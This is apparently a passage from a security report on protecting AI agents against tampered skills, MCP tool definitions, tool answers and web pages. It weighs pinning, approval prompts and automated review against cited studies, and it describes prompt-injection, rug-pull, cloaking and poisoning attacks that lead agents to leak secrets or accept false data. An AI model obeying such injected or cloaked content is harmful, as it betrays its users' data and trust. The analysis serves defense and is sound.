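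Arcade's *skills over mcp explained* describes how the draft handled hashes shortly before it became final. The server sends a list of its skills and, for each skill, a manifest with the address, size and SHA-256 hash of every file. The client fetches the files one at a time and can check each one before saving it. The agent program fast-agent already does this and refuses any file that doesn't match the manifest.

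The manifest covers every file, including those that a hash of SKILL.md alone would leave out. But the server also writes the manifest, so the client still needs its own pin, as it does with published hashes for tools. It has to save the manifest the user approved and compare later manifests with it.

That conflicts with one of the extension's main attractions, that an operator can change a skill once and every connected agent gets the new version. Servers can also generate skills for each user and mark the files as dynamic instead of providing hashes. A client can still hash what it receives, but it has no published hash to compare the result with, and it should require approval if files switch from fixed to dynamic.

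Under the draft, clients were to treat skill content as untrusted. They should show users which server a skill came from and must not run shell commands in its front matter unless the user has approved that skill. These rules limit what the client does by itself, but the model still reads the skill's text as instructions to follow.

OpenAI, which added support for the extension to its plugins on August 26, copies a server's skills when a developer submits a plugin. Later changes on the server don't reach users. Arcade criticizes this for removing live updates, the extension's headline feature. Copying has a clear security advantage because the operator can't quietly rewrite instructions that thousands of agents already follow, but a correction to a faulty skill also has to wait for a new submission.

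## How often pinned content changes, and what the alarms cost

A pin raises the same alarm for a corrected typo as for a hostile instruction, so its value depends partly on how many harmless changes people must review. Two studies from 2026 measured changes in the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers publish servers under fixed names. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither study shows how often those change, but both give a first idea of how stable MCP servers are.

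### Eighty-nine days of registry entries

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 over that period, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it at some point. Bharti hashed each server's whole entry (its descriptor) and, separately, its description, a blurb of at most 100 characters. He then counted the hash changes, each of which would have set off an alarm if the content had been pinned.

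| Time since the first hash | Servers with any change to the entry | Servers with a changed description |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The last row is the least certain because it covers only servers that joined early.

A few servers produced most of the changes. Three-quarters never changed at all, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of changes. This makes the daily rate misleading. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day, and if every change had hit a random server, the share changed after 30 days would have been

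$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 36\%.$$

The measured share was only a third of that, because the same servers kept changing.

Rechecking only the most changeable servers would miss most of those that later change. Bharti ranked servers by their changes early in the period, then checked which ones changed later. Among servers listed at the time of the ranking, rechecking the top 5% caught 26–29% of those whose entries changed, but only about 20% of those whose descriptions changed. When servers that joined later are included, it caught about 10% of all those with a changed description.

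The ranking had some predictive value. A server that had rewritten its description in the first half of the period had a 13.8% chance of doing so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only 5% of servers had an earlier rewrite to rank them by, and about half of the description changes were on new servers. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and regularly sweeping the whole registry to cover new servers.

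Descriptions also change more often on new servers. In a group of servers that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 3.6 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth. A user who pins an established server should therefore see fewer alarms than one who pins a server on the day it appears.

### A census of published versions

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a single snapshot of the registry in August 2026 that included each server's earlier versions. It covered 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of these, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Any rewritten description counted as a silent change, so many of these changes were probably ordinary edits.

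More worryingly, 370 servers kept their names but moved their remote endpoint, the address where clients send calls, to a different host. Kraishan assumes most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and installed clients get no notice of the move.

He also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for signs of eight kinds of weakness. The scanner found no tool poisoning, which is prompt injection hidden in a tool's definition. This is good evidence that blatant attacks like the published demonstrations are rare in the registry, but weaker evidence about subtler ones. The scanner looks for fixed patterns of text, so it can miss disguised or unusual wording. It recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories that Kraishan downloaded. He didn't run any servers, so the scan would have missed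 a server that sent clients something different from its public code.

The two studies report very different rates, 40.6% against 3.3% or 11.9%, mainly because they cover different servers and periods. Bharti measured what share of all servers changed within 30 days. Kraishan compared versions published over as long as 11 months and left out servers with only one version. His 3,242 servers with a changed description make up 36% of the servers with several versions but 15% of the whole registry. The 15% figure fits reasonably well with Bharti's 6.9% after 89 days.

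### Tool definitions change more often

Studies of the tools themselves suggest that pinning live definitions would raise many more alarms. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

For *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) ran 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared the tool definitions in successive releases. A user who had pinned every definition and installed all these releases would have received 2,004 alarms about existing tools, or about 95 a month across the 39 servers. The sample consists of official and heavily downloaded servers, which may change more than most. A single release can change dozens of tools. For example, one server added two inputs to 37 of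 its tools in one release. A client that combined each release's alarms into one would have shown at most 565.

### An illustration: one hostile change in 500

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a user pins $N$ servers, that a share $r$ of them raises an alarm each month, and that a share $p$ of the changes is hostile. The average time between hostile changes, in months, is then

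$$\frac{1}{N \times r \times p}.$$

Let $r$ be Bharti's 3.3% for descriptions and let $p$ be one in 500, which is an invented figure.

| | 40 servers | 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a month | About 1.3 | 33 |
| Average time between hostile changes | About 32 years | About 15 months |

The alarm counts are probably too low even for registry descriptions. A server that changes several times in the month counts only once toward the 3.3%, and servers added during the month aren't counted. When Bharti counted every change, he found about two a day per 1,000 entries, or roughly 60 a month. Pinning tool definitions would raise even more alarms. Since more harmless edits don't mean more attacks, each alarm would be less likely to be real.

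The user with 40 servers will probably never see a hostile change, and has little reason to keep reading the alarms. A company with 1,000 servers has more reason to read them and can spare the time, since 33 alarms a month at five minutes each take less than three hours. Staying attentive is harder, because the reviewer has to spot the one hostile change after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Reviewers are likely to start approving by habit, or to let a program approve for them, as some projects do with Dependabot's updates. Either way, the hostile change gets approved even though the pin detected it.

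### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than a pin would raise an alarm, and several studies from 2026 suggest that many users stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

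Anthropic also tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, the decline within a session is what we would expect if people got used to approving prompts.

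*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

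Reviewers may also become less thorough with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The proposals stayed about the same size, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. Some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

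This habit also does harm outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31, including a few of those 80, the permission prompt hadn't made the command's effect clear.

None of these studies tested alarms about changed tool definitions. Such alarms are rarer, so a user with a few stable servers might take them more seriously. But SSH users rarely seem to check fingerprints, even when a changed key triggers a prominent warning. An agent's user would also see the alarm among many similar-looking routine prompts.

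### Showing what changed

A client can make each alarm easier to judge by showing only the difference between the old text and the new. A reviewer can read one added sentence much faster than a full definition. To show the difference, the client has to save the old text as well as its hash.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs of an agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands, or access to secrets, without close review. But people who read diffs may simply be more careful. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), diff previews are among the most informative displays, but agents mostly use them for file edits. For commands, users typically see one line of raw text.

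In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to give people better information. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked them to approve or reject a simulated agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
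|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organizing them could be due to chance. People who saw the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. Each person made only 12 decisions, so the study can't show how they would have done after several hundred.

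### Tying changes to version numbers

Another proposal is to require a new version number for every change to a tool definition, as ETDI does, so that a change without one is easy to spot.

This would help reviewers decide which alarms to read first, but asking for approval at every new version could increase the number of prompts. In Bharti's data, 36.7% of servers had published their current version within the previous 30 days, although that figure includes newly listed servers. Only 3.3% changed their description in that time. A new version number also doesn't mean the update is safe, as the event-stream attack showed.

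### Asking only about permissions and destinations

A client could also ignore changes that give a tool no new power. Browsers already do something similar when they disable an extension because an update adds a permission. Ameur and colleagues propose a similar rule for MCP tools, where the client asks for approval again only if the new input schema might allow something the approved one didn't.

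Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a server with a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. A new release also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets each command. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would have found no problem. But a user who had allowed certain commands in one shell had not necessarily agreed to run them in another. None of the eight clients, software kits and scanners they surveyed was known to ask for new approval after such a change, although they could not determine whether two of them do.

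They compared several rules on the 39 server packages:

| When the client asks again | Prompts about existing tools |
|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| When the schema may allow something new | 645 |
| When calls that used to work might fail | 617 |

The rule in the third row triggers about a third as many prompts as a full pin. The compatibility rule in the last row triggers almost as many but silently accepts 412 changes that let a tool do more.

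The proposed rule would miss some prompt injection attacks because it ignores the 807 changes, out of 2,004, that affected only a tool's description or title. The WhatsApp attack worked through such a change to a description. To protect against both problems, a client would also have to ask the user about changed descriptions, which brings the total back up to at least about 1,450 prompts.

Endpoint moves to another host are a better candidate for a special rule because they are rare and easy to detect. Kraishan recorded 16,627 changes, and only 441 of them, about one in 38, were moves of this kind. He recommends that registries require new consent for these moves and that clients pin endpoint hosts in the meantime. Neither measure would catch a hostile description sent from the old host, so they can only supplement a pin on the definition.

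Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group had to allow or deny each action separately. Another group first set general rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

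The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior. Its members set 81% of their rules to "ask". When the assistant asked about an unwanted action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because people in the rules group never saw the actions they had banned outright. Still, it gives reason to doubt that people will read each prompt more carefully if there are fewer of them.

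### Automated review of changes

A model could read every change and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar for an agent's actions. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. According to an earlier Anthropic report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

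Suppose, again as an illustration, that a reviewer of changed tool definitions had the same error rates. If one of 500 changes were hostile, the reviewer would flag about two harmless changes and have an 83% chance of flagging the hostile one. A person would get about three alarms instead of 500, and each would have a nearly 30% chance of being real, up from one in 500. However, there would be a 17% chance that the hostile change got through without anyone looking at it.

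However, changed tool definitions may be harder to review than commands. Auto mode's action reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return, largely so that hostile text can't influence it. A reviewer of tool definitions has to read the definitions themselves, which an attacker could write to mislead it.

An automated verdict also has to be tied to the exact text it was based on. Bharti runs a scanner that uses a language model to judge registry descriptions. On July 28, 747 of its 18,543 verdicts were based on text that was no longer in the registry. In about half of these cases, the publisher had changed the description after the review, and in the rest, the scanner had read an outdated copy. The scanner now compares hashes whenever someone looks up a verdict and marks the verdict as stale if the description has changed.

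## Tool behavior and live data that a pin does not cover

Pinning a tool definition does not detect changes to the service itself, because the definition only describes the service. If the service runs on someone else's machine, the operator can replace its code, settings or data without changing the definition, and every pinned byte will still match.

### One call, two effects

In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that ordinary updates can have this effect. They sent identical tool calls to older and newer releases of four MCP servers and recorded what each release did or tried to do.

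| Server | The call | Newer release | Older release | Did the definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Create a repository, with no privacy setting | Makes it private | Makes it public | Yes |
| Azure | Create a cloud resource, with no network setting | Turns public network access off | Turns it on | Yes |
| Git reference server | A request containing a harmful argument | Refuses | Creates a file | No |
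| DBHub, a database server | A change to a database in read-only mode | Refuses | Changes the database | No |

In the last two rows, a pin on the definition can't distinguish the safe release from the unsafe one. In the first two, a client would notice the difference if it fetched the definitions again, but it might not do so in time. The model writes a call after reading one definition, and the user may take several minutes to approve it. Meanwhile, the operator may roll back to the older release or be running both during an update.

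Kim and Kang tested such a delay with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool. While a call waited for permission, the server changed the tool's default setting and announced the change. In all 12 trials the client sent the old call anyway, and the new default took effect.

Specifying important settings explicitly helps in some cases. When the call asked for a private repository, both GitHub releases treated it as private. But the older Azure release ignores the network setting even when the call specifies it.

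Kim and Kang's defense ties each call to the server release that the model wrote it for. A newer release may handle the call only if an analysis of its source code shows that the call would stay within what the user approved. In a test with six waiting calls, three of which had become unsafe, the system completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Requiring the original release blocked all six. The defense depends on a gateway and a registry that the user can trust, so it suits a company that runs its own servers better than a user who distrusts the operator.

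### Pinning a tool's answers

A user can test a service from outside. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose recording a tool's answers to a set of test calls and using them as a reference to check later whether the tool still answers the same way.

1. Record: while the user trusts the tool, the client generates test calls from the input schema, sends them and stores the answers. It tries extreme values, each of the allowed options, and calls with and without the optional fields.
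2. Standardize: it removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest in a fixed order.
3. Sample: at a later check, it secretly picks $m$ of the stored calls at random and sends them again.
4. Measure: it gives each new answer a distance from the stored one, between 0 (the same) and 1 (completely different), and takes the average.
5. Decide: it accepts the tool if the average is low enough. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or another program has to decide.

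If $r_i$ is the stored answer to test call $i$, $y_i$ the new answer, $c$ the standard form and $d$ the distance between two answers, the average is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(c(y_i), c(r_i)\big).$$

For example, if one answer in four is completely different and the rest match, the distance is 0.25. The threshold allows for the tool's normal variation and for sampling error. For a tool that always gives the same answers, the threshold is 0.06 with 512 test calls but 0.51 with seven, so a small set of test calls can reveal only drastic changes.

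The method can also find the right tool among several with identical descriptions. It picks the tool with the smallest distance, but abstains if another tool is almost as close.

### How many test calls are enough

The number of calls depends mainly on how differently the wrong tool behaves. Suppose that there are $N$ candidates, including the real tool, and that every wrong tool's expected distance is at least $\gamma$ larger than the real tool's. Chen and colleagues prove that picking the closest candidate gives a correct tool with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

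$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

In words, halving the difference between the tools quadruples the number of test calls, while adding candidates raises it only slowly. For a 95% chance of success ($\delta = 0.05$), the formula gives these numbers of calls per candidate:

| Candidates | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 185 | 738 |
| 10 | 48 | 300 | 1,199 |
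| 100 | 67 | 415 | 1,659 |

When there is only one candidate, the first row gives the number of calls needed to reject a replacement. This is usually the case when a client rechecks a server it already uses.

The proof assumes that the client picks the test calls at random and that one answer doesn't affect the next. The check gives little protection against rare changes. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues altered the answer to one input in twenty, and the check accepted 14 of 22 altered tools after using every stored test call.

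### Real tools over eleven weeks

Chen and colleagues also recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers and repeated the test calls eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

None of the changes looked malicious. Three of the tools reported weather data, which is supposed to change. A fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its answers and its original ones rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days, while the answers from two other tools on the same server didn't change.

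The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers' dependencies allowed a range of versions of a library that checks inputs, and after the reinstall the error messages had a different form. A lockfile that fixed the indirect dependencies would presumably have prevented this, but it could not have prevented the other four changes, which came from data outside the installed software.

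Pinning answers would therefore also raise alarms over harmless changes, and it would miss some changes. When Chen and colleagues applied a fixed rule with at most 32 test calls to the last set of answers, it rejected only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had one stored test call each.

### The check inside an agent

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave an agent based on an open-weight Qwen model 16 tasks that used calculators, unit converters and similar tools. They replaced the real servers with altered ones that had identical tool definitions but returned some wrong values. They identified the wrong values by repeating the agent's calls on the real servers and comparing the answers.

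| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among calls they could verify | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

With the real servers in place, the check refused nothing. The benchmark's score didn't reveal the problem, because it counted every task as successful even when the agent had received wrong values. A user who only looked at whether the agent had finished would probably have missed it too.

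All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One performs calculations on stored tables of numbers, but the test calls used tables that didn't exist, so the real and altered versions gave the same error. The other converts batches of units, and the program could generate only seven different test calls for it, none of which triggered the altered behavior. Repeating those calls would not have helped.

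The check also needed about 500 test calls each time. A simpler comparison that treats any difference as a complete mismatch did about as well with at most 32. It left 8 tasks with wrong answers and used a fifteenth as many test calls in total. Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results, so it needs a fresh test. The simpler comparison also works less well for tools whose answers naturally vary.

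### What the answers don't reveal

A tool can do harm without changing its answers. If an email tool sends each message correctly but also copies it to a stranger, the agent receives the usual confirmation. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the package postmark-mcp behaved well through fifteen versions before a 2025 update began secretly sending the messages it processed to an outside address. A package hash could have revealed the update, but comparing the tool's answers probably would not have.

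ProbeID also has a pin's usual weakness at first contact. If someone has already compromised the tool when the client records its answers, the wrong answers become the reference.

A dishonest server could also try to recognize the test calls and answer only those correctly. Picking the calls secretly makes this harder, but the agent experiment used the whole set each time, so a server that kept a log could have identified them. Some tools are unsafe to test without an isolated copy because, for example, a test payment would transfer real money.

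SHIELD, a system by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, avoids test calls by using the results of the agent's early real calls in a session as a baseline. It checks for missing fields, unusual numbers and changes in the amount of data, and can use a language model to judge whether a result is plausible. They tested it on servers that return genuine results for several calls and then manipulated ones, with the tool definitions unchanged.

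Across six models, SHIELD reduced the attacks' success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. It did worst when the server withheld data. SHIELD could detect the empty answers but couldn't supply what was missing, and at least 94% of these attacks still succeeded against each model. It also struggled to catch manipulated answers that looked normal. When the server returned real data about the wrong company or repository, attacks succeeded 74% of the time, down from 90.6%. SHIELD also flagged 7.7% of honest answers, or about one per 15-call session. An attack that starts with the first call can corrupt SHIELD's baseline.

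### Inputs without a reference copy

A pin is useful only if the agent will read the same content again and that content should not have changed. Most of what an agent reads fails at least one of these conditions. An email doesn't change after someone sends it, but the agent usually reads it only once, and the next email has different text. An agent may run the same search every day, but the results are supposed to change. In Chen and colleagues' census, one documentation search tool's answers varied widely between repeated calls, with distances of 0.83 to 1.00 from its earlier answers.

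| Input | How often it changes | How often the agent reads it | What a pin can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, AGENTS.md files, locked packages | Rarely | In many tasks | Applies: it covers the whole content |
| Tool definitions | Occasionally | In most tasks | Applies to the text, but not to the service behind it |
| Answers from a calculator or unit converter | Rarely, for the same question | Often | Applies partly: the client can repeat test calls |
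| Manuals, company policies | From time to time | Often | Applies partly: it reveals edits, most of them legitimate |
| Weather, prices, search results | Constantly | Often | Nothing to compare |
| Emails, chat messages, uploaded files | Rarely | Usually once | Nothing to compare: each one is a first contact |

For the last two rows, a client can still label the material as untrusted.

Ordinary web pages are hard to pin even when their text is stable, because an agent doesn't always receive the text. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, downloaded several thousand pages with a simple program and again with a full browser. When the server reported success to the simple program, about a fifth of the responses lacked the page's main content. Some were empty frames that a browser would have filled in, and others were error pages or bot checks. Any of these would fail a hash check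 against the real page, even if its text hadn't changed.

Mistaking a failed download for the real page can badly distort measurements of how often pages change. Zhang checked whether web pages still supported the claims that cited them. When he accepted every download that appeared successful, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have changed. After he excluded the failed downloads, the figure was 5.8%.

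A stable page isn't necessarily safe either. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found injected instructions on 9,676 pages in a large web archive from October 2025. Many came from site owners who wanted to deter or detect bots. Of the pages for which they could find a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. A client that first pinned one of those pages during that year would probably have pinned the injection too.

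### Pages that differ for agents and people

A website can also send an agent a different page from the one a person sees at the same address, a practice called cloaking that isn't always malicious. In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested the same TIME article repeatedly, changing only how his program identified itself. The site sent a normal web page of about 303,000 bytes to Chrome and Google's search crawler, but a plain-text version of about 13,000 bytes to any of three AI crawlers. On some of the magazine's other pages, the AI version contained ads, labeled as sponsored, that human readers never see.

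Changing the name an agent gives for itself may not hide it from such a site. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six web agents visit test sites and could distinguish all of them from people and from one another. Techniques meant to disguise the agents often made them easier to spot. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports similar results for six agent frameworks. Its classifier combined details of network traffic and behavior to separate agents, ordinary crawlers and people without error on a test site.

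Two demonstrations from 2025 show what a dishonest site could do with this. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a page that looked harmless to people but tried to get a secret key from agents. It succeeded with all three then-current models he tested. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five invented job applicants. One applicant's site gave AI systems an embellished résumé, and OpenAI's browser ranked her first, with 88 points out of 100. When the researchers supplied the résumé that people saw, she came last with 26. The false information was enough to change the ranking without prompt injection.

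Both were small tests on sites that the researchers controlled, and neither shows how common malicious cloaking is. Khodayari and colleagues' survey can't show this either, because a site that targets particular agents could have sent the archive's crawler a harmless page.

Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their technical characteristics to blend in with human visitors. Fayolle's results make this look unpromising, at least with current disguises. Zychlinski also proposes removing hidden text from pages and having a model with few permissions read them and pass only structured data to the planning model. This limits the damage even if the client does not detect the cloaking, but it would not have corrected the false résumé.

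SPLX recommends comparing what an AI system retrieves with a trusted copy. A client could, for instance, fetch the page once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser. The second request has to look like a person's, because the site chooses its response by the kind of visitor. Fetching the page from several places, as notaries do to check SSH keys, wouldn't be enough. A difference between the two copies is still weak evidence of an attack, because TIME's pages would fail the comparison, and so would many of the pages that Zhang's simple program couldn't read properly.

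Cloaking also matters for the few web pages worth pinning, such as a manual that an agent consults regularly. Someone who reads the manual in a browser and approves it may be approving text that the agent never receives. The client should show the reviewer the exact copy it fetched for the agent and pin that copy.

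## Why a poisoned first copy defeats a pin

Showing reviewers the exact copy that the agent will read keeps them from approving a different version, but they can still approve hostile text by mistake. Often nobody reads the first copy, and the client pins whatever arrives.

Let $r$ be the reference copy and $x$ a copy that arrives later. The client accepts $x$ when

$$H(c(x)) = H(c(r)).$$

This condition depends only on whether the two copies match, so if $r$ is hostile, the same hostile text passes every later check. A stronger hash function or more frequent checks would not help, because the comparison already works correctly.

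Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) describes a program that scans and pins the tools Workloft's own agents use. Workloft acknowledges that the program would record a server as good if someone had poisoned it before the first scan.

### Forty sources over a year

How much this weakens a pin depends on how often first copies are hostile and how often the agent meets something new. Here is an illustration with invented figures. An agent uses $N = 40$ sources. Each has a chance $p = 1\%$ of being hostile at first contact, and each harmless one has a chance $q = 0.5\%$ of turning hostile in any month. After 12 months, the expected number of hostile sources is

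$$N\left[p + (1-p)\left(1-(1-q)^{12}\right)\right] \approx 2.7.$$

Now suppose the pins are perfect, meaning the client notices every change and the user rejects every hostile one. Only the sources that were hostile from the start get through, and their expected number is $Np = 0.4$.

| How the agent meets its sources | Hostile sources accepted without pins | With perfect pins |
|---|---|---|
| The same 40 all year | 2.7 | 0.4 |
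| 40 sources, each met only once | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same 40, plus ten new ones a month that it reads once | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| The same 40, but the client loses its pins before the last visit | 2.7 | 2.7 |

In the first row, pins stop about 85% of the hostile sources, which is very good for a check that takes so little work. Even so, there is a one in three chance that at least one of the 40 sources was hostile from the start. After one month, pins would have stopped only about a third of the hostile sources, because the risk at first contact comes all at once, while the risk of a later change builds up over time.

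For sources that the agent meets only once, the pin changes nothing.

### When first contact is safe enough

Trust on first use has worked fairly well for SSH, even though hardly anyone seems to check fingerprints. One reason is that SSH users mostly worry about an interceptor, who has to be on the right network at the moment of the first connection. Someone who connects to a server for five years gives the interceptor one good opportunity. Comparing the server's key with what observers elsewhere on the network see, as Perspectives did, reduces the risk further.

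An agent's user also has to worry about the person who wrote the skill or runs the MCP server, because that person can influence what every user receives on first contact, wherever the request comes from.

First contact therefore seems safe enough when the user has another reason to trust the source, such as when a company's agent connects to the company's own server. Months of use by thousands of projects is a weaker reason to trust a package release, as event-stream showed. First contact can also be safe enough when little could go wrong, for instance if the agent has no private data and can't send anything.

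### Why agents make so many first contacts

An agent researching a question may open dozens of web pages that neither it nor its user has seen before. Agents increasingly find tools during a task too. According to *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), applications such as ChatGPT, Codex and M365 Copilot commonly start with a few built-in tools and a search function for finding more as needed. If the search covers a fixed catalog, someone can review and pin the whole catalog in advance. If it reaches unreviewed servers, the agent encounters new tool definitions mid-task, when the user may not be watching.

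Some first contacts are unnecessary. Coding agents often run each job in a fresh container, a temporary environment that is deleted when the job ends. If the client keeps its pins inside the container, they are deleted too, and in the next job it accepts the same sources as if they were new (the last row of the table). The fix is to keep the pins somewhere permanent, such as a file stored with the project's code, and to stop the agent from editing them.

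### The precedent in training data

Researchers have already dealt with both halves of this problem in training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways to get malicious examples into large public training datasets.

The first, split-view poisoning, happens after the curators have finished. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so an image can change between the day the curators list it and the day somebody downloads it. Some of the addresses in LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, were on expired domains that were for sale, and about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either one. A much smaller share was enough to do damage. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, the resulting model misclassified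 a chosen image 60% of the time.

This attack fails if the curators publish a hash of each image as they first saw it and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match its hash.

The second attack happens before the reference copy exists. Developers often train models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures the page before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from past editing records that an attacker with good timing could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot, although bans and limits on editing would probably have kept the real figure lower.

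A hash doesn't help here, because everyone who downloads the snapshot gets the same poisoned copy that Wikipedia published. The proposed defense is to delay the snapshot so that editors can revert bad edits first. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would let them revert 90% of bad edits in time, up from 50%. Waiting periods for new software packages rely on the same idea.

The response to the paper was mixed. Six of the ten datasets in the original study now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such hashes. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them.

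Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably just been resized or recompressed. The researchers looked for evidence of real split-view poisoning attacks and found none.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

First-contact poisoning of skills has already happened on a large scale. ClawHub is a public marketplace for skills written for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. On February 1, 2026, the security company Koi discovered a coordinated campaign there, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi audited all 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to come from a single operation. Trend Micro confirmed that some skills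 on the marketplace distributed a program that steals data from Macs, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

These skills were hostile when users first installed them, so pins would not have caught them.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ by a factor of about 100. Koi counted 12% of the marketplace as malicious, and Bitdefender reported about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first weeks. A later survey of 98,380 public skills confirmed 157 malicious ones, or 0.16%. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked those 157 and agreed that 95 were malicious; they judged the rest risky, unclear or harmless. The early ClawHub figures come from a new marketplace under attack, so the later survey's figure is probably a better guide to ordinary conditions.

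The difference matters a lot for pins. Here is the illustration again, still with 40 sources and a 0.5% monthly chance of turning hostile, but with different risks at first contact:

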